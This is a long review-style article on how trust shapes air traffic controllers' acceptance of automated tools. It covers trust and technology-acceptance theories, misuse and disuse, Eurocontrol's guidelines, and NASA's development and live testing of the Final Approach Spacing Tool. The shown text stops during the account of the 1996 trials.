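# Operator acceptance of automation: how trust decides whether safety-critical tools are used, and what that means for human oversight

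## What air traffic controllers do and what it means to accept a tool

Operator acceptance of automation is the willingness of air traffic controllers, pilots, ships' officers, clinicians and others who run safety-critical systems to use the automated tools their employers give them. Many designers hold that an automated tool succeeds only if its operators accept it, because a computer's advice has no effect if nobody follows it. But operators can like a useless tool or dislike one they use every day, and those who rely too heavily on a good tool may not notice when it fails.

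Air traffic control provides a long record for testing the principle. Computers entered US control rooms in the 1960s, and new tools have followed in every decade since. *Flight to the Future* (1997), the first of two reports on the subject by a US National Research Council panel, defines automation as any device or system that partly or fully does a job a human operator used to do.

### The controller's job

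The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) runs civil air traffic control in the United States and publishes a rulebook for controllers. According to the FAA's *General Control*, the system's primary purpose is to prevent collisions, and it also keeps traffic orderly and quick. Controllers must put separating aircraft and issuing safety alerts first, and they use judgment to rank their other duties.

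Separation means keeping every pair of aircraft at least a set distance apart, either horizontally or vertically. The FAA's *Radar Separation* sets the usual horizontal minimum at 5 nautical miles (about 9 kilometres) for aircraft en route and 3 nautical miles near airports. When two aircraft are closer than that, the FAA's *Altitude Assignment and Verification* requires a vertical gap of 1,000 feet for most aircraft up to about 41,000 feet. Two airliners flying toward each other, each at 480 knots, close a gap of 5 nautical miles in about 19 seconds. Controllers therefore have to work more with where aircraft will be in several minutes than with where they are now.

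The FAA divides the sky into sectors, blocks of airspace with fixed sides, floor and ceiling, and assigns each to a team of one to three people. The radar controller watches the display and talks to the pilots. A second controller, the radar associate, plans ahead and coordinates with neighbouring sectors. A typical flight passes through several teams' airspace, and at each boundary one controller hands it to the next. Controllers in the airport tower handle the runway and the aircraft close to it. Approach control, a radar unit that covers the wider area around one or more airports, guides departing aircraft out and lines up arriving ones for landing. En route centres handle the long stretch in between. Controllers give most instructions by radio, telling the pilot to turn to a heading, climb or descend to an altitude, or change speed, and the pilot repeats the instruction back.

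The 1997 panel concluded that many of the busiest regions could not handle growing traffic by hiring more controllers and making sectors smaller, because they had already divided their sectors about as far as they could. Every new boundary adds handoffs and coordination, and eventually the extra communication cancels the gain. Much of the pressure to automate comes from this limit.

Controllers share responsibility for keeping aircraft separated, but each is also personally responsible for it. The FAA's *Team Position Responsibilities* makes the whole team responsible for its sector and lists "ensure separation" as the first duty of both the radar controller and the associate. A controller who notices two aircraft dangerously close must not assume that a colleague has already seen them and warned the pilots. Before passing an aircraft on, a controller must also remove any conflict with the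 other traffic in their charge.

Controllers keep these responsibilities when a computer gives advice. IFATCA's *The Human in Future Air Traffic Control (ATC) Systems* (2003), a paper by the international federation of controllers' associations, describes a possible no-win situation in which the controller is accountable if following a computer's suggestion leads to an incident, and also if aircraft lose separation after the controller rejects it. The federation asked for guidelines to protect people who follow such advice. It has an interest in limiting its members' liability, but Contissa (2011), writing as a legal researcher, also placed liability in air traffic management mainly on the operators responsible for control and navigation. So a controller who declines a tool may be making a reasonable judgment about blame, whatever he or she thinks of the software.

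### What the machine does and what is left to accept

Automation can do four kinds of thing for a controller, and acceptance means something different for each.

Automation can show information. On a modern radar display, every aircraft has a data block, a small label with its identity and altitude that the computer keeps up to date. In the early days of radar, a controller might have had to identify an aircraft by asking the pilot to turn and watching which blip turned. Controllers now accept the label largely out of habit, reading it and continuing with their work.

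A tool can give an alert. Conflict alert warns a radar controller, with a sound and a mark on the display, that two aircraft are too close or soon will be. Minimum safe altitude warning alerts the controller when an aircraft's projected path would bring it too close to the ground or an obstacle. An alert points out a problem but leaves the controller to decide what to do about it. When approach facilities were getting conflict alert, the FAA (1977) told pilots that a controller would contact them about an alert only if the controller judged that action was necessary. Accepting an alerting system therefore means taking its alerts seriously enough to look, even if the controller then dismisses many of them.

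An automated tool can suggest an action. A landing-sequence aid, such as NASA's Final Approach Spacing Tool, proposes an order for the aircraft converging on a runway, and the controller can follow that order or choose another. In the cockpit, the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS) detects nearby aircraft on a possible collision course and gives the pilot an emergency manoeuvre to fly.

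Finally, automation can carry out an action. Since the 1970s, software has passed flights from one sector to the next without the conversation that controllers once needed, although controllers still start and accept these handoffs. Operators decide early whether to accept such automation, when they switch it on or agree to work with it, and may have little to accept or refuse after that.

The panel's second report, the National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998), sets out a finer scale of ten levels. At the lowest level the computer offers no help, and at the highest it decides everything and ignores the human. At level 4 the computer suggests one course of action. At level 5 it carries out the suggestion if the human approves, and at level 6 it does so unless the human vetoes it within a limited time. This difference matters when a controller is too busy to respond,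 because the action then goes ahead at level 6 but not at level 5.

The National Research Council panel wanted the level of automation to depend on the risk. A handoff to another controller has predictable consequences, but an instruction to an aircraft has less certain ones, because the pilot may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly. For uncertain and risky tasks like this, the panel recommended that automation only suggest a preferred action. It also advised that controllers carry out the suggestion by hand or by voice, since this encourages them to review its contents.

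A system designed only to make suggestions is useful only if controllers accept them, and controllers are free to refuse. They want to keep that freedom. IFATCA's *ATCO skills with the use of Artificial Intelligence and legal liability* (2025) restates the federation's policy that AI should only support controllers' decisions, not replace them. It adds that controllers should be free not to use an AI tool while liability remains unresolved.

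### One landing sequence, four terms

Suppose eight aircraft are approaching one runway from three directions, and a computer suggests a landing order to the approach controller. Large aircraft leave turbulent air behind them, so a small one needs a longer gap when it follows a large one, and a poor order wastes runway time. The controller has done this for years and already has an order in mind.

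Trust is the controller's attitude that the computer's sequence will help achieve the goal of a safe and steady stream of landings when the outcome is uncertain. The wind may shift, or a pilot may be slow to turn. Uncertainty is essential to the definition because a controller who could verify the whole sequence at a glance would not need to trust it.

Acceptance is the controller's willingness to use the sequence. Researchers can measure it with a questionnaire after a trial, or by observing whether the controller keeps the list on the display and consults it shift after shift. The two results can differ because people sometimes rate a tool generously in front of the engineers who built it, or complain about a tool they would hate to lose.

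Controllers rely on the tool when they give the headings and speeds that produce the computer's sequence of aircraft, without first working out another sequence. They can accept the tool but rely on it very little, treating it as a second opinion. They may also rely on a tool they would rather not have, because a supervisor insists on the computer's sequence or the traffic is too heavy for anyone to plan by hand.

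Calibration is the match between the controller's trust and the tool's reliability. The tool's sequence might be workable 98 times in 100 in clear weather, but only 70 times in 100 when thunderstorms block the usual paths. A controller who trusts it as much in a storm as in clear weather trusts it far too much in the storm. A colleague who saw it fail in one storm and has ignored it ever since trusts it too little, and misses good advice on clear days. An acceptance survey would record one satisfied user and one dissatisfied user, but not that both are badly calibrated.

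### The principle and its three meanings

The National Research Council panel urged the FAA to adopt human-centred automation, a more formal design philosophy related to the principle that a tool needs its operators' acceptance. The panel's 1998 definition covers the whole life of a tool. Designers should choose what to automate by "the need to compensate for human vulnerabilities and to exploit human strengths". Controllers, like most people, are weak at watching for rare events and projecting several flight paths forward in time, and strong at solving unfamiliar problems and negotiating with one another. Users and human factors specialists (who study how people work with equipment) should both take an active part in development. Evaluation should use carefully designed experiments and simulations with real people taking part. The organisation should then introduce the tool gradually, with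 attention to training, differences between facilities and what users require. Once the tool is in use, the organisation should monitor its operation very carefully and respond quickly to what it finds.

The panel's definition describes a process and does not mention acceptance, so one could follow every step and still produce a tool that controllers dislike. IFATCA's 2003 paper follows the panel's wording closely but adds "human acceptance" to the things that need attention when automation is introduced. The addition is natural for a body that represents controllers, but it changes the idea. Involving controllers in design might make the tool better, because they know things that the engineers do not. It might also make controllers view the tool more favorably because they helped design it, whether or not it is better. Only the first effect is a reason to expect safer or more efficient traffic.

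Practice has often fallen short of the definition. Lee and Davis (1995) wrote in *The Development of the Final Approach Spacing Tool (FAST)* that US developers of advanced air traffic automation had historically left controllers out until the end of the process. Thirty years later, IFATCA still complained that controllers tend to join only at the simulator or validation stage, after others have decided what the tool is for.

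The principle itself can mean at least three things:

1. Acceptance is necessary for use. Operators will not use a tool that they do not accept.
2. Acceptance is enough for benefit. Once operators accept a tool, the safety or efficiency that its designers promised will follow.
3. Trust is what produces acceptance. Operators accept a tool because they trust it, and reject it because they do not.

People slide between these easily, but one can hold any of them without the others.

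The claim about use is most plausible for advisories, which a controller can ignore. It is weaker where an employer can order people to use a tool. The FAA already tells controllers to prefer automated procedures to manual ones when workload, communications and equipment permit. But the 1997 panel expected that operators who had to use a tool they distrusted would find inventive ways to disable it. A tool that operators disliked but kept using properly for years would be a good test of the claim.

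There are reasons to doubt the claim about benefit, which is the boldest. If a tool's landing sequence is no better than the one controllers would have chosen, it won't help them land more aircraft, even if they all follow it. Acceptance can also do harm. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, warns that when automation consistently performs well, people may come to over-rely on it and lose skill. If so, the danger grows with the tool's success, and a high acceptance score could be an early sign of over-reliance.

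The claim that trust decides whether operators use a tool is the hardest to settle because it is about causes. The 1997 panel observed that a reliable, accurate and useful tool may still go unused if the operator believes it is untrustworthy, and psychologists have built models of how such beliefs form. But a controller could think a tool is excellent and decline it for fear of liability, or accept a mediocre one because it removes a tedious chore. People could also come to trust a tool because they have grown used to it. A correlation between trust and acceptance is consistent with all of these explanations.

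Theory, programme histories, experiments, surveys, alert records and accident investigations should each be checked against all three claims, because hardly any of this evidence bears on them equally. A survey can measure stated acceptance and trust without showing whether anyone used the tool. Alert records show what operators did but seldom why. An accident investigation can establish that people relied on a system that failed them, which counts against the claim about benefit, but it cannot show how many accidents the same reliance prevented.

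## Theories of why operators use or refuse automation

The idea that trust decides whether people use automation came from studies of simulated factories. In the 1980s Bonnie Muir, a doctoral student in the psychologist Neville Moray's group at Toronto, began asking people who ran a simulated plant how much they trusted its machinery, and comparing their answers with what they did. John Lee, a later student of Moray's, also asked operators how much they trusted themselves.

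### Trust against self-confidence

Lee and Moray (1992), in *Trust, Control Strategies and Allocation of Function in Human-Machine Systems*, used a simulated pasteurisation plant. Participants could run parts of the plant by hand or leave them to automatic controllers. The experimenters introduced temporary and continuous faults. After each trial, participants rated their trust in the system from 1 ("not at all") to 10 ("completely"). Patton (2023), in a dissertation reviewing this research, *The Influence of Trust, Self-Confidence and Task Difficulty on Automation Use*, reports that the study had 18 participants.

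Lee and Moray proposed that operators choose automatic control when their trust in it exceeds their confidence in their own manual control. For example, an operator who rates their trust in the machine at 7 and their own skill at 9 would work by hand. Another operator who trusts the same machine less, at 5, would still use it if they rated their own skill at 3.

Lee tested this in four experiments on the plant, which he reported in his dissertation, *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (1992), and published in part with Moray in 1994. In outline, the model predicts the share of time a person spends in automatic control from three things: that person's share in the previous trial, trust minus self-confidence, and a fixed personal leaning toward or against automation. It accounted for between 60.9% and 86.5% of the variance in the use of the plant's three automatic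 controllers, and it also held in a further experiment with different faults. Those figures are high for psychology, though habit and personal leanings, rather than trust, explain some of the variance.

Trust fell after a fault and recovered slowly. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of the field, describes the recovery with a first-order equation, in which trust closes a constant fraction of the remaining gap in each period. Suppose a fault lowers a controller's trust in a repaired tool from 8 to 3, and each shift closes a fifth of the gap. Trust then rises to 4, 4.8 and 5.4 over the first three shifts, and reaches only about 7.5 after ten.

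By that equation alone, trust would eventually return to 8, but in Lee and Moray's plant it never fully recovered. Lee and See suggest this is because an operator who has switched to manual control can no longer see how well the automation would have done. Low trust therefore leads to less use, which removes the evidence that might restore trust. But an air traffic advisory, such as a suggested landing sequence, stays on the display, so a controller who ignores it can still notice that it would have worked. If this explanation is right, controllers should regain trust in an advisory sooner than in automation that acts by itself.

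Trust also depends on the kind of fault. Muir and Moray (1996) found in a similar plant that any sign of incompetence reduced trust, and that a small fault with unpredictable effects reduced it more than a large constant one. People can learn to correct for a constant error. A controller could adjust for a tool that always leaves gaps five seconds too short, but not for one that is occasionally wrong for no visible reason.

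### Misuse, disuse and abuse

In *Humans and Automation*, Parasuraman and Riley (1997) classified the ways the choice to use automation can go wrong. They define use as operators voluntarily turning automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which shows up as poor monitoring or biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting automation that would have helped. They name false alarms as a common cause of disuse, because designers often set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the danger is. When a danger is rare, most alarms are false even in a good system.

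Their fourth term, abuse, describes designers and managers automating whatever they can without regard for the effect on human performance, leaving operators with whatever tasks remain. Abuse can cause both misuse and disuse. For example, if a control centre installs a poorly tuned alert and its controllers ignore it, the centre's decision to install it led to the disuse.

*Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (Kelly, Boardman and colleagues, 2003), a literature review for the European air traffic organisation Eurocontrol, describes Moray's objection to how researchers inferred misuse. He argued that missed faults do not prove complacency. An operator with several jobs should check a machine less often if it almost never fails, and even the best possible schedule of checks will miss some faults. To establish complacency, a researcher has to show that the operator checked less often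 than the best schedule required. This matters after an accident, when investigators can be sure only that the operator missed a failure.

### What trust rests on

Lee and See hold that trust guides reliance but does not determine it. They distinguish three kinds of information on which people base their trust:

- Performance is what the automation does and has done. A controller has watched the landing sequences work for a month.
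- Process is how it works. The controller knows that the software allows for the longer gap behind a heavy aircraft.
- Purpose is why somebody built it. The controller knows that the designers meant it for a single runway in ordinary weather.

Operators can infer one of these bases of trust from another, for instance by guessing at a tool's method from its results. Lee and See argue that trust with several of these bases is more robust than trust with only one. A controller who knows a tool only by its good record has no other reason to trust it after it fails, but one who also understands its method may see why it failed and keep trusting it where that cause is absent.

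Lee and See connect poor calibration with Parasuraman and Riley's two errors. Trusting a machine beyond its capability makes misuse more likely, and trusting it too little makes disuse more likely. They add two finer measures. Resolution is how much trust changes when capability changes. For example, resolution is poor if a controller's trust slips only from 9 to 8 when a storm makes the tool far less reliable. Specificity is whether trust matches the particular function and moment, so that it falls when the storm arrives rather than a week later. A controller can therefore have about the right trust in a tool on average but trust it too little in clear weather and too much in storms.

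A general readiness to trust machines seems to be a separate matter. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a scale of complacency toward automation detected 53.4% of the automation's failures, compared with 18.7% for low scorers. Lee and See suggest that trusting people may adjust better to what a machine can do, but say the idea needs more study.

### Usefulness and ease of use

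The Technology Acceptance Model, published in 1989 by the information systems researcher Fred Davis, explains the use of office software without mentioning trust. In the model, two beliefs shape a person's intention to use a system, and the intention leads to use. Perceived usefulness is how far the person believes the system would improve their work performance, and perceived ease of use is how far they believe using it would be free of effort. Ease of use can also make a system seem more useful, because a program that takes less effort leaves more time for the job.

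Davis tested his questionnaire in two studies with 152 users of four programs. In the first, usefulness correlated with people's reported use at 0.63 and ease of use at 0.45. People will put up with an awkward program if they need what it does, but ease of use does little to make a useless program appealing. However, Davis relied on self-reported use, and his users were mostly free to choose whether to use a program. Researchers have since tested the model on controllers, mainly with surveys.

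Davis, like Lee and See, drew on an older theory by the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein, in which beliefs form attitudes, attitudes form intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. Davis differs from Lee and See over which beliefs matter.

### When relying pays

These theories explain why operators use or refuse a tool, but not when they should rely on it. A calculation can show when they should, at least if mistakes only waste time.

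The approach controller in the earlier example receives a suggested landing sequence. Planning a sequence by hand takes 20 seconds. Five in 100 of the controller's own sequences go wrong, and each of those adds 200 seconds of extra turns and radio calls, so working by hand takes 20 + 0.05 × 200 = 30 seconds on average. Following the computer's sequence takes 5 seconds, plus the same 200 if it is wrong. Checking it first adds 15 seconds. We assume, generously, that a check catches every bad sequence and that the controller then plans by hand, which takes another 30 seconds on average. If *e* is the share of the computer's sequences that are wrong, following them unchecked takes an average of 5 + 200*e* seconds, and checking them first takes 20 + 30*e*.

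| Average cost per sequence | By hand | Follow unchecked | Check first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear weather, computer wrong 2 times in 100 | 30 s | 9 s | 20.6 s |
| Storm, computer wrong 30 times in 100 | 30 s | 65 s | 29 s |

Following the computer without checking it takes the least time when it is wrong less than about 9 times in 100. Between that rate and 33 in 100, checking takes the least time, and above 33 in 100 the controller should ignore the tool. Relying on the computer can save time even when it makes more mistakes than the controller. If it is wrong 8 times in 100, following it without checking still takes only 21 seconds on average, compared with 30 by hand, because it saves so much planning.

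But controllers act on the error rate they perceive, so a choice that is sensible given their beliefs can still waste time. Suppose one controller saw the tool fail badly in a storm and now believes it is wrong 40% of the time in any weather. By that estimate, following the tool would take 85 seconds per sequence, checking it 32 and working by hand 30, so the controller works by hand. On a clear day, this disuse wastes 21 seconds per sequence. A colleague who has seen the tool only on clear days believes it is wrong 2% of the time and keeps following it in the storm. This is misuse, because following the tool then takes 65 seconds per sequence instead of the 9 the colleague expects, and checking it would have taken 29.

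Misjudging one's own skill does similar harm. A controller who thinks that his or her sequences never fail will expect working by hand to take only 20 seconds, so checking the computer will never seem worthwhile. Lee and See report an experiment in which people had more confidence in themselves than in automation that copied their behaviour and performed exactly as well. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002) also lists wrong estimates of each option's value among the causes of both errors.

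The answer also depends on the stakes. If each bad sequence took ten times as long to repair, following the computer without checking would be the fastest choice only if it were wrong less than about once in 125 times. Where a mistake could bring two aircraft too close together, a controller may not weigh that risk against seconds saved at all.

### Where the theories disagree

Davis's model predicts that controllers will use a reliable sequencing tool less if it takes six clicks to open than if it takes one. Lee and Moray's comparison of trust with self-confidence predicts no difference, since the extra clicks change neither. Lee and See's broader model makes the same prediction as Davis's because it includes the effort of engaging the automation.

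Lee and Moray predict that controllers will use a tool less as they become more skilled if the tool stays the same. Davis's model predicts a decline only if they also come to believe that the tool adds less to their work, and a highly skilled controller may still welcome a tool that saves 20 seconds. Taking the time saved into account can also favour the tool when the controller makes fewer errors, as when the computer is wrong 8 times in 100 and the controller 5.

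Kelly and colleagues note that controllers rely on conflict alert, called short-term conflict alert in Europe, despite its known reliability problems. Davis's model could explain this, since controllers may find the tool useful enough to tolerate its faults. But trust could also explain it, because controllers know those faults well, and Muir and Moray's results suggest that people can trust a machine whose faults they can predict. A better test would be a tool that became more reliable without becoming more useful. That should raise trust, but in Davis's model it should not increase use.

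Patton's three experiments give some support to Lee and Moray's comparison. In a simulated warehouse, people used the automation more when their trust in it was high relative to their self-confidence. Making the task harder did not change how much they used it, but it didn't change their self-confidence either. In a second task, where people had to spot hostile ships, their use of the automation differed between the easiest and hardest of four difficulty levels. In the third experiment, use depended on how heavy the workload felt, as well as on changes in trust relative to self-confidence.

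### When attitude and behaviour come apart

Published studies have found, on average, only a weak correlation between participants' trust in automation and their use of it or agreement with it. Patton averaged the reported correlations and got 0.15, which would mean that trust accounts for about 2% of the differences in behaviour. The individual correlations ranged from −0.23 to 0.71, and three negative ones came from Lee and Moray's 1992 study. Patton and Wickens (2024), in *The relationship of trust and dependence*, likewise concluded that more trusting people do not necessarily depend on automation more.

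This result can be consistent with Lee's 60.9% to 86.5% because Patton's average compares different people, while Lee's model follows the same person from trial to trial. One controller may habitually rate a tool 8 out of 10 and another 5, though both use it equally, and each may still use it less in the week after their own rating drops by two points. So trust may explain why a controller's use changes but be a poor predictor of which controllers will use a tool. Researchers who survey a control room once and compare the answers are therefore measuring the link between trust and use where it is weakest.

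Workload and orders can also determine whether operators use a tool, regardless of how much they trust it. Heavy traffic can push controllers to use a tool they distrust, but it can also leave them too busy to set up one they trust completely. Patton cites an earlier review's theory that trust and reliance are less closely related when operators have less freedom to decide. If so, trust would be a poor predictor of use wherever a manager has made the tool compulsory.

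Liability is another such pressure. Lee and See describe an experiment in which participants could delegate control of a pump either to automation or to what they believed was another operator, though the same automation controlled the pump both times. Trust was more closely related to delegation when participants thought they were dealing with a machine. The experimenters suggested that this may be because people share responsibility with a human partner but feel fully responsible when the partner is a machine. A controller who remains accountable for the computer's mistakes also has reason to feel fully responsible.

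Concern about job security could even reverse the relationship between trust and use. Controllers who expect a tool to replace them may resist it because they think it works. None of the theories accounts for this motive, and it would be easy to mistake for distrust.

For the same reasons, a record of which tools are switched on is a poor measure of trust. Kelly and colleagues point out that controllers may leave a trusted tool off because they think they can do better, or leave a tool open and ignore what it displays.

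### Eurocontrol's design advice

Eurocontrol commissioned its trust guidelines after a decade of simulation trials with new planning tools. In one trial, the expected capacity gains did not appear, and controllers' mistrust of the tools was among the reasons given. The guidelines have three volumes, one of which is Kelly and colleagues' literature review. Another, *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems: Principles* (Kelly, 2003), gives developers 22 principles, which Kelly says come more from practical experience than from academic study.

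Several of Kelly's recommendations follow the theory closely. Training should aim for appropriate trust, and where a tool is unreliable it should teach controllers not to trust it. Because distrust is harder to change than trust, developers should not give controllers an unreliable tool unless everyone knows it is a prototype. Instructors should explain when and why a tool makes errors, so that controllers can find ways to compensate. Kelly also warns against using training to make up for a badly designed display.

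He judged from experience with short-term conflict alert that controllers will accept a false alarm rate of a few per cent if the system never misses a real close conflict. Parasuraman and Riley had stressed the harm that false alarms do. Kelly and colleagues cite a small air traffic simulation in which a missed conflict lowered trust more than a false alarm did, which they attribute to its graver consequences. Designers can usually reduce one kind of error only by allowing more of the other, so following the advice to avoid misses tends to mean more false alarms.

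Much of the rest concerns how to introduce a system. Controllers should try a new tool on live traffic data in "shadow mode", without controlling any aircraft through it, before they depend on it. The change should come before a centre reaches the limit of its capacity, because controllers under pressure go back to their old routines. The control centre in Rome spent eight months on training and transition, starting with sessions between 11 pm and 4 am, when traffic was light. It kept part of the old system as a fallback but never had to return to it. These measures let controllers watch the automation work at little risk, a chance that Lee and Moray's operators lost when they switched to manual control.

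Other principles aim to increase trust, whether or not the tool deserves it. Kelly recommends involving a substantial share of the workforce in development (Rome involved 20%), partly to improve the system and partly to create a feeling of ownership that those controllers will pass on to colleagues. He also wants controllers to train their colleagues, who may believe them more readily than they would believe the developers. But Lee and See advised designers to "design for appropriate trust, not greater trust", and a feeling of ownership does not help a controller recognize when the software is wrong.

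The guidelines also recommend measuring trust with questionnaires during simulations, and Eurocontrol's *Guidelines for Trust in Future ATM Systems* (2003) include an index for this. But Kelly and colleagues found that controllers tend to treat trust as all or nothing, using a tool only once their confidence in it passes some threshold. One controller interviewed for a European research project said that a tool "would never be trustworthy again if it failed". If many controllers feel that way, a whole group of them could stop using a tool while the average trust score fell only slightly.

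## A landing-sequence tool designed with controllers

In a 1968 FAA report, D. A. Martin and F. M. Willett described one of the first computer aids for spacing landings. It told approach controllers which speeds and headings to give arriving aircraft so that they would land at closer and more even intervals. In tests with traffic the landing rate rose, but controllers rejected the system because it increased their workload.

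NASA engineers returned to this failure when they planned a successor. In *Simulator Evaluation of the Final Approach Spacing Tool*, Davis, Erzberger and Green (1990) judged that the design had been sound but that 1960s technology, especially the lack of an adequate display for controllers, had limited its effectiveness. Five years later, Katharine Lee and Thomas Davis of the NASA project gave the same explanation for its limited acceptance. (They are not the John Lee and Fred Davis who developed theories of trust and technology acceptance.) This explanation suited the engineers, who were about to try the same idea with better computers, but it also implied that controllers given a good display would welcome such advice.

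### What FAST calculated

The successor was the Final Approach Spacing Tool (FAST), one of a family of NASA tools for arriving traffic. Two others, the Traffic Management Advisor and the Descent Advisor, helped en route centres deliver aircraft to the edge of approach control's airspace at planned times, and FAST was used from that point on.

The 1990 version of FAST, built around Denver's airport, first predicted when each aircraft would reach the runway if nothing delayed it. It assigned the aircraft a landing time about 11 minutes before touchdown and made that time final at about 8 minutes. The aircraft got its predicted time if that left the required gap behind the one ahead. Otherwise, it got the nearest time that left enough of a gap. A large aircraft had to stay 3 nautical miles behind another large one and 5 behind a heavy one, and FAST converted these distances into 78 and 125 seconds.

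Suppose a heavy aircraft is due to land at noon and a large one behind it could land 90 seconds later. Leaving aside a small safety buffer, FAST would schedule the large one for 125 seconds after noon, a delay of 35 seconds. It would first try a lower speed and, if that was not enough, a longer path, such as a later turn toward the runway. The advised speed appeared in orange on the aircraft's data block, and a coloured arc on the display marked where to turn.

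In January 1990, five controllers tried FAST in a simulation. Three worked at Denver and two had recently retired from the San Francisco area. The average time between most pairs of landings fell from 92.8 to 83.0 seconds, or from 38.8 to 43.4 landings an hour. All five said their workload fell, and they liked the speed and turn advisories most. However, the runs with FAST also used the two en route tools, so traffic reached the controllers better sorted and the gains were not due to FAST alone. The experimenters had also told the controllers to follow the advisories strictly, so the simulation could not test whether they would have chosen to.

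NASA then adapted FAST to Dallas/Fort Worth, where several runways take arrivals at once and the tool also had to choose between them. FAST used rules that the engineers drew from more than 2,000 hours of simulation with controllers. Isaacson, Davis and Robinson (1997) explain in *Knowledge-Based Runway Assignment for Arrival Aircraft in the Terminal Area* why they used rules instead of simply minimising delay. An earlier researcher had tried to minimise delay with a formula that included workload as a series of terms, and controllers had found the results unacceptable.

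Each aircraft began with a default runway, usually the nearest. Every six seconds FAST updated its plan and looked for aircraft that might do better on another runway. It estimated how much delay each switch would save across all the traffic, then checked how the switch would affect workload. These checks included how busy the new runway would be and whether the aircraft was unlike those around it, such as a propeller aircraft in a stream of jets, because controllers find similar aircraft easier to space. FAST then worked out a complete new landing order for the most promising switch, and dropped the switch if it created a conflict between aircraft. It showed the controller a switch only after the switch had passed these checks several times in a row, so that the advice would not keep changing.

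FAST used fuzzy reasoning to set the landing order. Fuzzy reasoning treats a statement such as "this order saves a lot of delay" as true to some degree rather than as either true or false. *Fuzzy Reasoning-Based Sequencing of Arrival Aircraft in the Terminal Area* (Robinson, Davis and Isaacson, 1997) reports that the rules weighed delay and conflict avoidance together, and that the developers refined them with controllers over several thousand hours of simulation.

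The engineers were willing to give up some efficiency to suit controllers. Their rules allowed a runway switch that added delay if it spared a controller enough work. They also listed trust among the requirements for a usable tool, because a controller who waits to see whether a good suggestion works out may find that it can no longer be followed.

### Three groups of controllers

Lee and Davis describe how NASA brought in controllers in stages. Retired controllers from the San Francisco area came first and worked simulated traffic several days a week. Studies with them found that FAST lowered their workload and the number of instructions they gave. They could tell the engineers whether the displays were readable and the advice made basic sense, but they did not know Dallas/Fort Worth.

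NASA therefore formed a development team of three controllers, a supervisor and a training specialist from the Dallas/Fort Worth approach control. Every six to eight weeks they tested the software in simulations that lasted an hour or more, with 80 to 100 aircraft arriving an hour. Afterwards they reviewed their decisions with the engineers, often using a replay. They found that advice meant to cut delay sometimes made the traffic more complicated to handle. They also changed their minds about some of their own habits. For example, FAST proposed sending certain aircraft from the southeast over the airport to a runway on the west side, a route the facility did not favour. The team came to see that this eased the load on the controller handling the east runway.

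After two years the engineers realised that these few people were teaching FAST their own style of control, which other controllers did not necessarily share. They added an assessment team of six more controllers and two supervisors to judge when FAST was ready for live traffic. Some of the team were pleasantly surprised that they could handle more aircraft without feeling taxed, but others thought they already did well enough without it.

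The development team's most important decision was to split FAST into two versions. "Passive" FAST would show only the landing order and the runway. "Active" FAST would later add speeds and headings. So the Dallas controllers postponed the features that the five controllers in the 1990 simulation had liked best, which were also the most similar to the advice controllers had rejected in the 1960s. A better display had not been enough to make the Dallas controllers want that kind of advice, at least at first.

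### Why the team hesitated

Lee and Davis attribute the split directly to the team's caution. The software was immature, and its benefits were still hard to see. But the team had other worries, some of which came out only after many months:

- Helping to build the tool could imply that the facility's controllers were inefficient, and the FAA might respond by cutting jobs.
- Their colleagues would hold them responsible for how FAST turned out.
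- The FAA might order controllers to follow FAST's instructions while leaving them liable for the consequences.
- FAST might take over the interesting part of the work.

A questionnaire about trust in the software might have missed all of these, because none is a belief that the tool would give bad advice.

Over three years the team became much more favourable to FAST. The engineers changed the software where they could and otherwise negotiated compromises. They learned enough about the Dallas/Fort Worth operation to earn the controllers' respect, and learned to offer reassurance as well as talk about benefits. Once the team was satisfied that FAST would not replace controllers, its members began to promote the tool to their colleagues.

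Shadowing was the turning point in the team's view of the software itself. In a room near the airport, FAST ran on live radar data and displayed its advice on a separate screen while other controllers worked the real traffic without it. The team could listen to the radio and compare what FAST would have done with what happened. They often saw one side of the airport overloaded when FAST would have spread the arrivals more evenly. Lee and Davis add that more experienced controllers would have balanced the runways better than in the case they illustrate, so FAST's advantage over the facility's best controllers was probably smaller. Still, shadowing gave the team evidence about the tool's performance, which reassurance about jobs did not. The team's opinion rose while the software, the evidence and the relationship with the engineers were all improving, so it is impossible to say how much each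 contributed.

By then the project treated acceptance as a goal in itself. Lee and Davis called acceptance "the key measure of the software's success", and NASA needed a way to measure it.

### The Controller Acceptance Rating Scale

NASA adapted its scale from the Cooper-Harper scale, which test pilots use to rate how an aircraft handles. The controller's rating covers the controller and software working together, just as a pilot's rating covers the pilot and aircraft. NASA reversed the numbers so that 10 is best.

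After a session, the controller answers up to three yes-or-no questions in order, and the first "no" narrows the choice of ratings. A controller who answers "yes" to all three chooses between the top ratings.

| Question | What a "no" means | Ratings after a "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Is the system controllable? | Controllers could not keep aircraft safely apart | 1 |
| Is it tolerable? | Major deficiencies; adequate performance would take too much work | 2 to 4 |
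| Is it satisfactory? | It works, but its deficiencies warrant improvement | 5 to 7 |
| "Yes" to all three | – | 8 to 10 |

Within each band, the rating depends mainly on how hard the controller had to work to make up for the tool's faults. Suppose that during a rush no aircraft came too close to each other and the workload was reasonable, but the tool suggested several wrong positions in the landing order. The controller answers "yes" to the first two questions. If the controller thinks the errors need fixing, the third answer is "no", and the rating is 7 if correcting them took moderate effort or 5 if it took a great deal. The controller then explains the rating and says how confident they are in it.

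A rating of 10 on the scale requires nearly complete agreement with the advice, so a tool meant to improve on controllers' plans can lose points by proposing something better than the controller had in mind. The over-the-top route, for example, would have counted against FAST until the team accepted it.

The scale also doesn't measure whether controllers would choose to use the tool on an ordinary day. In *Development and Validation of the Controller Acceptance Rating Scale (CARS)*, Lee, Kerns and Bone (2001) assume that acceptability is highly correlated with actual use. In the live tests of FAST, they found that ratings were higher when controllers felt less frustrated and made less effort. Workload measures, including frustration, explained about 36% of the variation in the ratings.

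### The live tests of 1996

Passive FAST guided live traffic at Dallas/Fort Worth over six months in 1996. *The Passive Final Approach Spacing Tool (pFAST) Human Factors Operational Assessment* (Lee and Sanford, 1998) reports that controllers used it in 25 rush periods and that observers also watched 12 rush periods without it. Each aircraft's data block showed its number in the landing sequence, with a runway beside it if FAST proposed a runway change. Controllers could reject any of the advice.

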